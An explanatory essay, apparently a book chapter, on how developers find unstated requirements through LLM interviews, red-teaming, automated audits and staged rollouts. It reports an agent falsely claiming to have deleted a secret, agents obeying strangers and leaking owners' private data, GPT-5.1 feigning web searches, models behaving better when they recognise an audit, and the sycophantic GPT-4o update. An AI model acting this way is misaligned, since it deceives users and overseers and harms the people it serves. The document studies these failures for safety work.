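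The best interviewers, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5, recovered about 82 and 81 percent, while models with downloadable weights recovered between 42 and 49 percent. Asking more did not guarantee a better result, since Opus 5.5 averaged 5.5 rounds of questions and Opus 5 needed nine. A detailed opening from the customer could also make the interview worse. The Claude models drew out 71 percent of the 14 facts that the customer always withheld when the opening was vaguest, but only 54 percent when it was most detailed. Perhaps a customer who starts with precise figures seems to have said everything.

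Another language model did the scoring. A person checked its verdicts on the final documents from three conversations and agreed with 36 of 51, or 70.6 percent. The errors partly cancelled out, since the model credited the interviewers with 35 facts and the person credited them with 32. So the overall figure of 60 percent is a reasonable rough estimate, but small differences between models mean little.

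Earlier models did much worse on a different test. In *ReqElicitGym*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed details from complete specifications for 101 websites, producing vague requests with 632 hidden requirements. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, could ask a simulated user up to 20 questions, one at a time. The best, DeepSeek V3.2, uncovered 32 percent of the requirements. GPT-5.2 used nearly all its questions and uncovered 13 percent.

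The models elicited almost none of the requirements about how a website should look. DeepSeek V3.2 elicited nearly half of those about what users could do and what information the site should show, but only 1 percent of those about style, and no model did better on style. Most people can say whether they want a dark background if asked, so the main problem was probably that the models' questions didn't cover style. A checklist of topics might help, and Jin and colleagues propose something similar. For subtler matters of taste, showing people a prototype would work better than any question.

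In *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations*, Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read transcripts of twelve interviews, each about an hour long, that people at the cybersecurity company eSentire had already conducted. With its best setting, the model found every requirement that the interviewees had stated. About six of the 22 requirements it listed had not been stated. Usually, someone had mentioned doing a task by hand, and the model had listed this as a wish to automate it.

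The model also inferred 104 "latent" requirements from the transcripts and a description of the company's tools. Two experts at eSentire judged, on average, that 75 percent of these would save time. They agreed only moderately about which ones, with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. One expert gave the top rating to 57 percent of the suggestions and the other to 27 percent.

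Saving time is also a weak test of whether people want something. One suggestion was to transcribe analysts' calls and assess them automatically. This would save team leaders hours of listening, but the analysts might object to a machine monitoring every call. A tool that looks for unstated requirements could therefore propose a feature that violates one. Sivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a better definition of latent requirements would consider ethics, law and whether the people affected would accept the requirements.

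Ye and Liu (2025), in *U2F*, used language-model agents to look for "unknown unknowns" in 218 descriptions of engineering work. In one example, someone who wants a sharper night camera learns that better lighting might solve the problem and also deter intruders. Judges found the agents' proposals 14 percent more novel than those of a simpler method, and about as feasible. But customers would not necessarily notice if a novel idea were left out, and the study did not test whether any project had suffered for lack of one.

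### Requirements that nobody has noticed

The Oracle and ReqElicitGym tests hide requirements and count how many an interviewer recovers. Someone has to know a requirement before they can hide it, so the tests measure how well a model gets people to pass on what they know. A perfect score would not show that the model could find a requirement nobody had noticed.

A question about such a requirement may even count against the interviewer. In ReqElicitGym, the simulated user has instructions to say politely that it does not care about anything outside its list. If the interviewer asks whether blind people will be able to use the site, and the original specification did not mention them, the user will dismiss the question and the interviewer will have wasted one of its 20 turns. A real website owner, asked the same question, might have realized that they did want blind people to be able to use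 the site.

The simulated customer in these tests can confirm only what is on its list, so the tests cannot detect an unstated requirement that the list lacks. This is true even when the list comes from real records. Oracle's list came from a finished project, so it could include things that the engineer and the customer learned during the project, but nothing that both had still missed after four months.

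Good questions can expose gaps whether or not the test rewards them. In a conversation from the Oracle study, GPT-5.6 Sol asked whether the system's queries must only read the database, and then whether to block other queries in the meantime. The customer had not decided either point. The model also asked what counted as a successful query, how to compare two sets of results, and when to start and stop the clock for response time. Its final document listed eleven open decisions.

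Only one of these four subjects, the timing, was clearly among the six unsettled questions that the researchers had listed beforehand, so the model raised important matters that nobody had planted. Its questions were also useful in practice. The researchers later chose a provisional measure of response time that excluded the time the database took to run a query. A system that took 14 seconds by this measure might exceed the 15-second limit if the customer decided to include the database, and the document's note would explain why the result had changed.

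The reply shows that a language model can ask the right questions, but Liu and colleagues point out that the conversation does not establish whether the customer had considered these matters before. A language model played the customer, and it said "We haven't decided" when its information did not include an answer. If someone had asked the real customer whether a system for answering questions should be able to delete data, they might have immediately said "of course not". The question would then have revealed an unstated requirement, which the simulation recorded as undecided.

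To measure discovery, researchers would have to ask the system's future users such questions, keep a dated record of the answers, and compare it with the complaints made after release. Unlike a fixed list of hidden answers, this comparison would also show which complaints none of the questions had covered.

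## Can red-teaming find requirements nobody has stated?

Red-teamers provoke the system and watch what it does, whereas interviewers learn only what somebody thinks to mention. Red-teamers can therefore find behaviour that nobody thought to ask about, though they still have to recognise it as a failure.

### From the brief to the report

The US military used the term "red team" in the 1960s for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. At AI companies, a red team may be made up of people or other AI models. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises and 104 research papers, and drew up questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise.

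For the hospital robot, the company would first write a brief naming the robot's version, its safeguards, the harms to look for and what would count as success. It might then give two security specialists and a nurse a robot, an empty ward and two weeks. They would block doorways, give contradictory orders, send parcels to patients who have gone home, and record each response. Someone would then decide which responses were failures and how serious they were. The final report would explain how to reproduce each failure and list the risks the team did not test, and the company would make someone responsible for each repair.

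A company can brief a red team to check for known harms or to explore freely. When checking for known harms, the team works through a list, such as hitting a person, leaving the route or opening the compartment for a stranger, and the company can compare the resulting count between versions. When exploring, the team spends time with the robot and reports anything that seems wrong, which could reveal a requirement missing from every list.

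Testers given an open brief may still search narrowly. Feffer and colleagues describe testers with limited time who kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Crowdworkers and visitors at live events had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, whereas two companies reported six or seven months of testing before a release. A very vague brief can also produce findings that have little to do with how people will use the system.

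In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) later measured how much the wording of a brief matters. They turned instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions, gave each to the same attacking model and ran 22,500 attacks on five other models or copies of itself. Naming a different area of harm, such as psychological instead of physical harm, changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with about 1.31 for switching the target model.

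Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 percent when they did not. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined harm (15.1 percent) than when they did not (18.7 percent). The examples and definitions came from only five original texts, so other differences between those texts may partly explain these results. But if a team finds few harms of some kind, its instructions may be partly responsible. Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-teaming exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

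### The oracle problem

Every test needs some way to tell a right result from a wrong one. Software testers call this an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one the **oracle problem**. They can check a program that adds numbers against a calculator, and they can treat almost any crash as a failure. But when the robot announces a patient's medication in a shared room, its own records show a prompt and accurate delivery, so a tester who relied on them would miss the privacy problem.

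Suppose a program grades recordings of 1,000 deliveries by checking whether the robot hit anyone, left its route, arrived late or opened for the wrong person. It will pass the announcement every time, even if it grades a million deliveries. A nurse who watched the same recordings would probably object to the first announcement.

The nurse might never have listed this rule, because that would have meant imagining the room, the visitors and the drug's name unprompted. The recording supplies these details, so the nurse only has to react, like the person who saw children gambling with dice. People can even sense a problem before they can name the rule, as when OpenAI's expert testers felt that a model was slightly off.

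*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that they often took their criteria for harm from earlier datasets, classifiers or grading prompts without stating them. It also compared eight graders on identical outputs. The choice of grader and cutoff changed the measured attack success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked safer.

In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) points out that attackers who look only for harms developers have already defined will miss any others, however skilled the attackers are and whether they are human or automated. Gaikwad found that one current model, when prompted in languages other than English, produced harms that English benchmarks had missed.

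A language model can grade without a fixed list of requirements if someone asks it whether anything looks wrong, but it needs to know what matters in the setting where the system is used. Microsoft's red team found that model graders worked well for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech. They were less reliable in medicine and cybersecurity, where the team relied on human experts.

People without the relevant knowledge make poor oracles too. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that annotators who rate technical material about nuclear reactors may be unable to judge how dangerous it is. A team of robot engineers could watch the bedside recording and notice only that the loudspeaker sounded clear.

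### What companies' red teams have found

The six exercises in the 2024 review involved models that are now long obsolete, including GPT-4 and the first Claude. Feffer and colleagues report that every exercise found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. No exercise led a company to cancel a release. But behaviour that other tests missed doesn't necessarily break an unstated requirement, and much of what these teams looked for, such as offensive language, was already a known harm.

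*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is a broader record of red-teaming, from Microsoft's team. Like hazard analysis, the team's method starts from possible harm. The team asks what a system can do and where people will use it, because the same model can do more damage summarising patient records than helping with fiction. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish this work from safety benchmarks, which measure "preexisting notions of harm".

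In one case, the team gave an image generator prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss", without mentioning gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the genders by hand. No attacker was involved, since any office worker might write such prompts. But the team already knew about gender stereotypes and was looking for them, so the exercise tested for a known harm.

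In another case, testers played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone seeking mental health advice. The team had no standard for judging whether a chatbot had responded badly, because Microsoft was still developing one with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The exercise therefore exposed requirements that nobody had decided yet, and testers could not settle them by objecting to a transcript.

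Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it, yet most safety research assumes an attacker. They do not count how many of their findings involved new kinds of harm, so their experience shows that red-teaming can lead to new categories, but not how often it does.

### Two weeks with six agents

Open exploration of agents produced clearer examples in February 2026. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with email accounts, file storage, memory and access to a chat server. Each agent had an owner who configured and controlled it. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and looking for faults. The paper describes eleven cases, several of which involved expectations that people seldom write down.

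| Unstated expectation | What happened |
|---|---|
| An agent serves its owner, and other people cannot simply give it orders | Agents carried out most requests from other people that did not look harmful, and one disclosed a list of 124 emails |
| A response should be in proportion to the problem | One agent disabled its owner's email setup to protect another person's secret |
| Information can be private even if nobody has labelled it so | One agent disclosed its owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details |
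| A task comes to an end | Two agents kept up a conversation for at least nine days |

The first expectation is hard to turn into a rule. The software gave each agent its owner's identity, but an agent with an email account also has to deal with other people. Most owners would want it to answer a colleague's question about a meeting but not to hand over the inbox. Many requests fall between these two, and an owner may have no view on them. Shapira and colleagues argue that such agents lack a reliable model of whom they serve, whom their actions affect and what they owe to each party.

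Another unstated requirement was that an agent's amends should be in proportion to the harm it caused. One agent had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them complained. The agent offered to remove that researcher's name, which most people would probably consider a reasonable start. But it kept making larger concessions until it agreed to leave the server, and it stopped helping other users. Its owner then told it to stay.

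In several cases, the researchers already had the requirement in mind, as when they planted private information to see whether an agent would protect it. The disabled email setup is better evidence of discovery. The researcher wanted to know whether an agent would keep a secret from its owner, and the agent did not reveal the secret's content. A grader that checked only this would have passed the agent. The owner saw at once that something else had gone wrong, and wrote "You broke my toy". The original email was also still in the mailbox, although the agent had reported deleting the secret.

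People can raise false alarms too. The nine-day conversation was a deliberate follow-up to an earlier incident. In that incident, an owner thought two agents were stuck replying to each other and shut one down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages.

Shapira and colleagues showed that these failures can happen but did not try to estimate how often. The agents ran on early software with faulty scheduling. They also refused some harmful requests, including one to forge an email's sender.

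### Automated audits

A small team can read only a limited number of conversations, so developers increasingly use language models as auditors. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a program in which one model plays the users and simulates the tools while a second model, the target, responds. A third model scores the transcripts for qualities such as deception and flattery. People still write the starting scenarios, and the first trial used 111 of them to test 14 models.

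Some of those models tried to report wrongdoing at fictional companies. Anthropic's researchers varied the scenarios to find out what prompted this. In some versions the supposed wrongdoing was explicitly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy, and models sometimes tried to report it anyway. Almost anyone would agree that an agent should check whether there is something to report before it accuses its employer. The automated audit produced the behaviour, but a person had to think of the harmless version that made it obvious the models lacked this judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that its scores do not capture everything it wants from a model, and recommends reading transcripts as well.

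Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the collection to 181 scenarios. The developers get ideas from brainstorming, other research, conversations with colleagues and real incidents. Incidents can reveal requirements the developers would never have imagined, but only after the failure has happened somewhere.

Models can also recognise that an audit is a test, and may behave better because of it. Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, which reduced signs of such recognition in Claude models by a median of 47.3 percent. But this also made the opportunities for bad behaviour that the testers had planted less conspicuous, and some models overlooked them.

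*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests auditors on 56 models built with hidden behaviours. Auditors' success varied greatly with the method used to train in the behaviours. Like the tests of interviewers, this one covers only what its designers had already thought of.

### Rare situations and ordinary ones

Red-teaming has an advantage over random sampling when failures are rare. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10 percent chance of containing it. A tester who suspects where the weakness lies can test for it directly, and a single example proves that it exists. In two weeks, the agents' testers found failures that an owner might not have met in months of routine use.

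But testers have to suspect a problem before they can test for it, and they often share the developers' blind spots. All twenty people who tested those agents were AI researchers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, discusses the criticism that in-house teams favour the developers' categories of harm over those that users might name. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop whose participants thought the method useful for known risks but limited for unknown or chronic ones. For example, a two-week exercise would not reveal that a patient gradually stops asking nurses for help because the robot is always there.

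A red team looking for malicious use also tends to miss problems that arise in ordinary use. Grigorev only wanted to remove some duplicates, and the journalist who ended up with a dozen eggs had only asked about prices. A red team hired to think like thieves might spend its two weeks on the robot's locked compartment and never send an ordinary box of tablets to a shared room. The company could reduce this problem by including nurses and former patients on the team and asking some of them to use the robot normally. Microsoft's team already plays ordinary users as well as attackers.

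### Do the findings predict later incidents?

No published study appears to have compared a red team's findings with the incidents that followed release. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. They took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of bad behaviour in these replies with the rate after the new model's release.

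They also tried to predict changes using prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past. Like red-team prompts, these were selected for being likely to cause trouble. In 13 cases where the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly seven times, about as often as chance, while the ordinary conversations did so twelve times. Hard cases can therefore be a poor guide to what will become more common in everyday use.

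The simulation could reveal new behaviour as well. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues conclude that an automated audit of the replies would have exposed this "calculator hacking" before the model's release. The requirement it broke probably wasn't new, since pretending to have searched is a form of deception. They did this analysis after the behaviour was already known, and it concerns one fairly common failure. For a later model, GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

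A direct comparison would have to include failures that no attacker caused. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a collection of agent incidents, including some without an adversary, that evaluators can use to check which observed kinds of failure their tests cover. Until someone makes such a comparison, a red-team report with few findings offers limited reassurance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that failing to identify risks does not imply that the risks are low.

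## What do staged rollouts catch, and what do they miss?

A staged rollout can reveal failures that no red team thought to look for, because real users use the system in ordinary ways. Starting small limits both the damage and what developers can see, and automatic monitoring covers only what someone chose to measure.

### Four forms of gradual release

Developers can release a system gradually in four ways, which they often combine. The hospital could use any of these when the robot company offers new software.

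| Form | In the hospital | What the team monitors | What triggers a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The new software plans each trip while the old software drives | Differences between the two plans | A plan that would have caused a collision or broken a rule |
| Small share of users | One robot in 20 gets the new software | Collisions, stoppages and failed deliveries | A rate clearly worse than that of the other robots |
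| A/B test | Half the wards, chosen at random, get it | Delivery times and nurses' ratings | Worse results than in the other wards |
| Expansion by place or task | The robot serves one corridor in daytime, then others | Incidents, complaints and requests for help | A serious incident, or a situation outside the operating scope |

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new software receives real inputs but nothing acts on its outputs. It can't hurt anyone, but developers also can't see how people would react to it. If the software would have announced a patient's medication, the announcement would appear only in a log, and someone would have to read the entry and imagine who in the room would have heard it.

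OpenAI's simulated deployments are a form of silent running, because users never see the new model's replies. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates of bad behaviour were off by a median factor of 1.5. The method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It also replaces only one reply per conversation, so it may miss how users and the model adapt to each other over several turns.

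Agents are harder to run silently because they need to see the results of their actions, and an unreleased agent could do real damage on a live system. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the results. A judge model, asked which of two runs was real, initially chose the simulated one only 11.6 percent of the time. Once the simulator could consult the original conversation, the code, past results and read-only services, this rose to 49.5 percent, which means the judge did no better than chance.

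*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a method from the ride-hailing company Uber for releasing a feature to a growing share of users. In the paper's example, the feature reaches 1 percent of users on the first day, then 5, 20, 50 and 100 percent over the next four days. Until the last day, an equally large group keeps the old version for comparison. Software monitors how many sessions include a successful login, an order or a crash. Repeating an ordinary significance test every hour would raise too many false alarms, so the software uses a sequential test, which allows for repeated checks. If the new version is doing significantly worse, the software alerts the developers, and either they or the software can switch the feature off.

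Engineers call the first small stage a **canary release**, after the birds miners used to detect gas. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* explains that this stage can reveal a fivefold increase in crashes but is too small to detect subtle effects. The navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*. Google's *Canarying Releases* points out that a canary release requires some way to judge whether a change is "good" or "bad". It therefore faces the same oracle problem as red-teaming.

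Finding out in an A/B test whether the new version is better usually takes more users than finding out whether it is broken. If a share q of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)). This is about 21 when q is 5 percent but only 4 when q is 50 percent, so the margin of error is more than twice as wide at 5 percent. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, therefore advise their colleagues at LinkedIn to move to 50 percent as soon as the risk looks small, and to stay there for at least a week because a single day would give too much weight to heavy users.

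A slow rollout can expose more users to a harmful change than a fast one and still fail to detect the harm. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that reduces revenue by 1 percent. A two-week test on 10 percent of users would miss the loss, even though it exposes as many people as 1.4 days of full release. A two-day test on 50 percent of users would reveal it, with exposure equivalent to only one day of full release.

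Rollouts that expand by place or task lack this kind of comparison, because one hospital corridor is not a random sample of all corridors. Developers instead have to judge individual incidents, as Waymo did when it took its cars off freeways. Zhao and colleagues warn that a feature tested in a couple of cities can still be risky when a company releases it everywhere.

### How many trips does a pilot need?

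Suppose a condition occurs with probability p on each trip, independently of other trips. The chance that n trips all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A lorry might block a driverless car's view of a police officer directing traffic once in 100,000 trips. A pilot of 10,000 trips would have a 9.5 percent chance of including such a trip. A fleet making 500,000 trips a week would meet the condition about five times a week, so the company could finish its pilot without a problem and then have several in the first week of full service. It would need about 300,000 pilot trips for a 95 percent chance of seeing the condition at least once.

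The same calculation shows that a pilot with no failures doesn't rule out many failures across the fleet. If none of the pilot's n trips fails, the highest failure rate consistent with that result, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For large n, this is about 3/n, which statisticians call the **rule of three**. After 10,000 trips without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 150 failures a week across the fleet.

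Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting operations without complications. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a company would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its driverless cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The same rule gives this distance, which is 3 divided by the death rate. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety before release.

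The rule is even less reassuring for small groups of people. Drug-safety specialists apply it separately to groups defined by age or sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 200 of the 10,000 pilot trips carried passengers in wheelchairs, and none of those went wrong, the failure rate for these passengers could still be 1.5 percent.

The gap between testing and use is even larger for language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that evaluations usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while widely used models receive billions a day. They use the requests that came closest to causing a failure in a small test to estimate the risk at a larger scale. But someone has to define the failure first, so the method cannot forecast violations of a requirement nobody has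 thought of.

Even when a fleet meets a condition its cars can't handle, the company may not notice the failure. If the fleet meets the lorry five times a week and the car fails every time, but only one failure in ten leads to a complaint or an alarm, the company will hear about the problem roughly once a fortnight. If no failure led to either, the company could run the fleet for years without learning of it.

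### Conditions that a pilot never meets

More trips help only if the condition can occur during the pilot. In a city without trams, p is zero for any problem involving trams, so the formula gives zero for every n. Similarly, testing a hospital robot only during the day cannot reveal that it wakes patients at night. The rule of three does not help either, because it assumes that later trips will resemble those in the pilot.

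A developer can partly fix this by choosing pilot sites for their differences. The hospital might include a ward with shared rooms and a night shift in the first month, even if both are inconvenient. But the team has to guess which differences matter, and will probably choose the ones it already worries about.

A short trial misses effects that appear only after it ends. Xu and colleagues describe keeping about 5 percent of users on the old version for a month or more after release to learn whether the measured effect lasts.

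Other effects appear only when nearly everyone has the new version. Poland's political parties, for example, would have had little reason to adapt their posts to Facebook's new ranking if only 1 percent of users had received it.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, passed a small A/B test but failed within days of full release. It made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, which AI researchers call sycophancy. It could also validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

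OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, several reward signals score the model's replies for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

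The new model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. But none of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, so the company had no figure to weigh against the good results, and it decided to launch.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

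*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and gives a somewhat different account. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Users in the A/B test had also been more likely to return each day, a measure that had become important to the company. If the employees are right, the testers had identified the fault, and the company gave more weight to the A/B test results.

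A larger A/B test would not have helped. The flattery was already common enough for testers to notice in ordinary conversations, but many users responded with a thumbs-up or came back the next day, and OpenAI counted both as signs of success in the test. Adding more users would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the model.

After the full release, users complained publicly and shared the model's replies, including one that said a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. This was evidence that anyone could read and judge, much as a nurse could judge a recording of the bedside announcement. OpenAI could have discovered the flattery before launch by asking people to check a sample of replies for it, or by taking its testers' unease more seriously. Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on OpenAI's account of the episode, thinks the biggest mistake was trusting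 the automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

Returning to the old version did not fully solve the problem, because that version, from late March, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the "last couple of" updates were too flattering. A/B tests compare a new version with the current one, so they are poor at revealing a fault that both share.

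### A rule that OpenAI had already written

OpenAI had already written this requirement into the February 2025 edition of its *Model Spec* (2025), its published guidelines for how models should behave. A section headed "Don't be sycophantic" says the assistant should help users rather than flatter them or always agree with them, and gives the example of a user who wants an opinion on a haiku. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticises OpenAI for releasing the update despite this rule.

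By the tests used for other failures, this was a stated requirement that the model did not meet. OpenAI had written the rule but did not check before launch whether the model followed it. Training on thumbs-up ratings, a proxy for helpfulness, strengthened behaviour that the guidelines prohibited.

OpenAI also says it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. That made flattery more dangerous, because agreeing with someone's delusion can do far more damage than giving a haiku undeserved praise.

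This use did not surprise OpenAI. The same guidelines discuss a user who has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will forgive him, and they reject a reply that simply reassures him. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's staff had debated the risks to emotionally vulnerable people in 2020, when the companion app Replika was using its technology. The company seems to have missed the scale. By April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

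### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give testers' judgements more weight and sometimes to add an early testing phase for volunteers.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI added the missing measurement by scoring replies for sycophancy, and it used the scores in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main model scored 0.052 on an offline test, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. The A/B tests had the same form as before, but they could now detect sycophancy because OpenAI had started to measure it.

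In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI reported that replies that didn't meet its standards in sensitive conversations had fallen by 65 to 80 percent. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes new evaluations, including one for emotional reliance on the model.

Problems that affect few users are hard to find in average ratings. OpenAI estimated after GPT-5's release that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Even if all of them switched from liking the model to disliking it, its approval rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. An A/B test could easily miss a drop that small, so someone has to look for these users separately.

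OpenAI has since added simulated deployments to its checks. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the model made no attempt to get around a safeguard that reviews its actions. If every task gave it an opportunity, the true rate could still be as high as one attempt in 18,000 tasks, by the rule of three. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

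These measures make another such failure less likely, but they leave open what OpenAI would do if its testers again disliked a model that users loved. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

### Who bears the cost of discovery?

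The best argument for gradual release is that some problems can't be found any other way. OpenAI writes that it can't predict every issue and that real-world use shows what matters most to users. Waiting can also do harm. If a driverless car is safer than the average driver, keeping it off the road until it has driven 275 million miles without a failure could lead to avoidable deaths.

Releasing gradually also reduces the number of people a mistake hurts. If an update seriously harms one user in 100,000, releasing it to 500 million users at once would harm 5,000 people. If the company starts with 1 percent of users and notices the harm before expanding the release, the update harms 50. But those 50 people are no safer than they would have been in a full release, and everyone else benefits from what happens to them.

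Whether this is fair depends partly on whether they agreed to take the risk. OpenAI's volunteer phase is an improvement in this respect because participants know they are trying something new, but volunteers may be more confident and better informed than the people most at risk. Bystanders, such as pedestrians near a driverless-car pilot or visitors to a hospital that uses a robot, usually have no choice.

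A company can also less credibly claim to be learning from release if it already knew about the danger. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its technology in the Replika period and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could also have measured sycophancy before release instead of leaving it to be discovered through harm to users.

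Some harms also last after the software is withdrawn. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases do not prove that ChatGPT caused each crisis, and they were not confined to the few days of the April update. But they show that restoring an old version within 24 hours is a limited safeguard, because it stops further exposure but does not undo what has already happened.

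Developers can therefore more easily justify learning from release when the likely harm is small and reversible, and when they have already tried simpler ways of finding it. The hospital could reasonably try a faster delivery schedule for a week and return to the old one if patients slept badly. It should first test the robot's announcements with invented names and empty parcels, because it cannot undo the disclosure if a visitor hears what medication a patient takes.

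## Can a system infer what was left unsaid, or ask?

Developers would have fewer requirements to find before release if a system could handle gaps in its instructions by itself. New hospital staff manage with incomplete instructions because they notice how colleagues have arranged things, leave unfamiliar equipment alone and ask when they are unsure. Researchers have tried to give machines each of these habits.

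### Clues in the surroundings

People have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) use that arrangement as evidence of what people want. In their main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which suggests that she has been careful not to break it.

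The robot considers many reward functions that Alice might have. For each one, it simulates how she would have behaved and works out how likely the room would be to end up as it is now:

P(room | θ) = Σ P(past | θ)

Here θ is the set of weights in Alice's reward function, and the sum covers every past that ends with the room as the robot finds it. The robot picks the weights that best explain the room and adds them to the reward for its task.

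Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. The vase would certainly have survived if she cared about it, but would have had only a (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, chance of surviving if she didn't. A robot that started with even odds and finds the vase intact should be about 97 percent sure that she cares.

If Alice never had a reason to walk near the vase, it would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the odds that she cared would stay even. In one experiment, a robot that knew where Alice had started broke a vase that was far from her route. When the robot did not know her starting point, it also considered routes that passed the vase, so it avoided breaking the vase.

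The method can also infer tasks. A robot that found two apples in a basket near some trees began picking apples, although its stated reward was zero for everything. Shah and colleagues are not sure this is desirable, because a robot might do a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set.

These experiments used small grid worlds in which the robot knew exactly what each action would do. The researchers had also given it a list of features that included broken vases. A designer who puts broken vases on the list has already thought of them, so the experiments show that a robot can infer the missing weight for a listed feature, but not that it can discover a feature the designer never listed.

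The preference must also have left a physical trace. A ward looks the same whether or not nurses lower their voices at a bedside, so the delivery robot could not infer the privacy rule from the state of the ward.

### Avoiding side effects

A robot can also avoid some harm without knowing what people want, if its designers penalise it for changing things unnecessarily. One version penalises any difference from how the robot found the room. Another, called relative reachability, penalises the robot for making situations harder to reach than if it had done nothing. This rule heavily penalises breaking a vase because no later action can make the vase intact again.

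Shah and colleagues compared both penalties with their own method:

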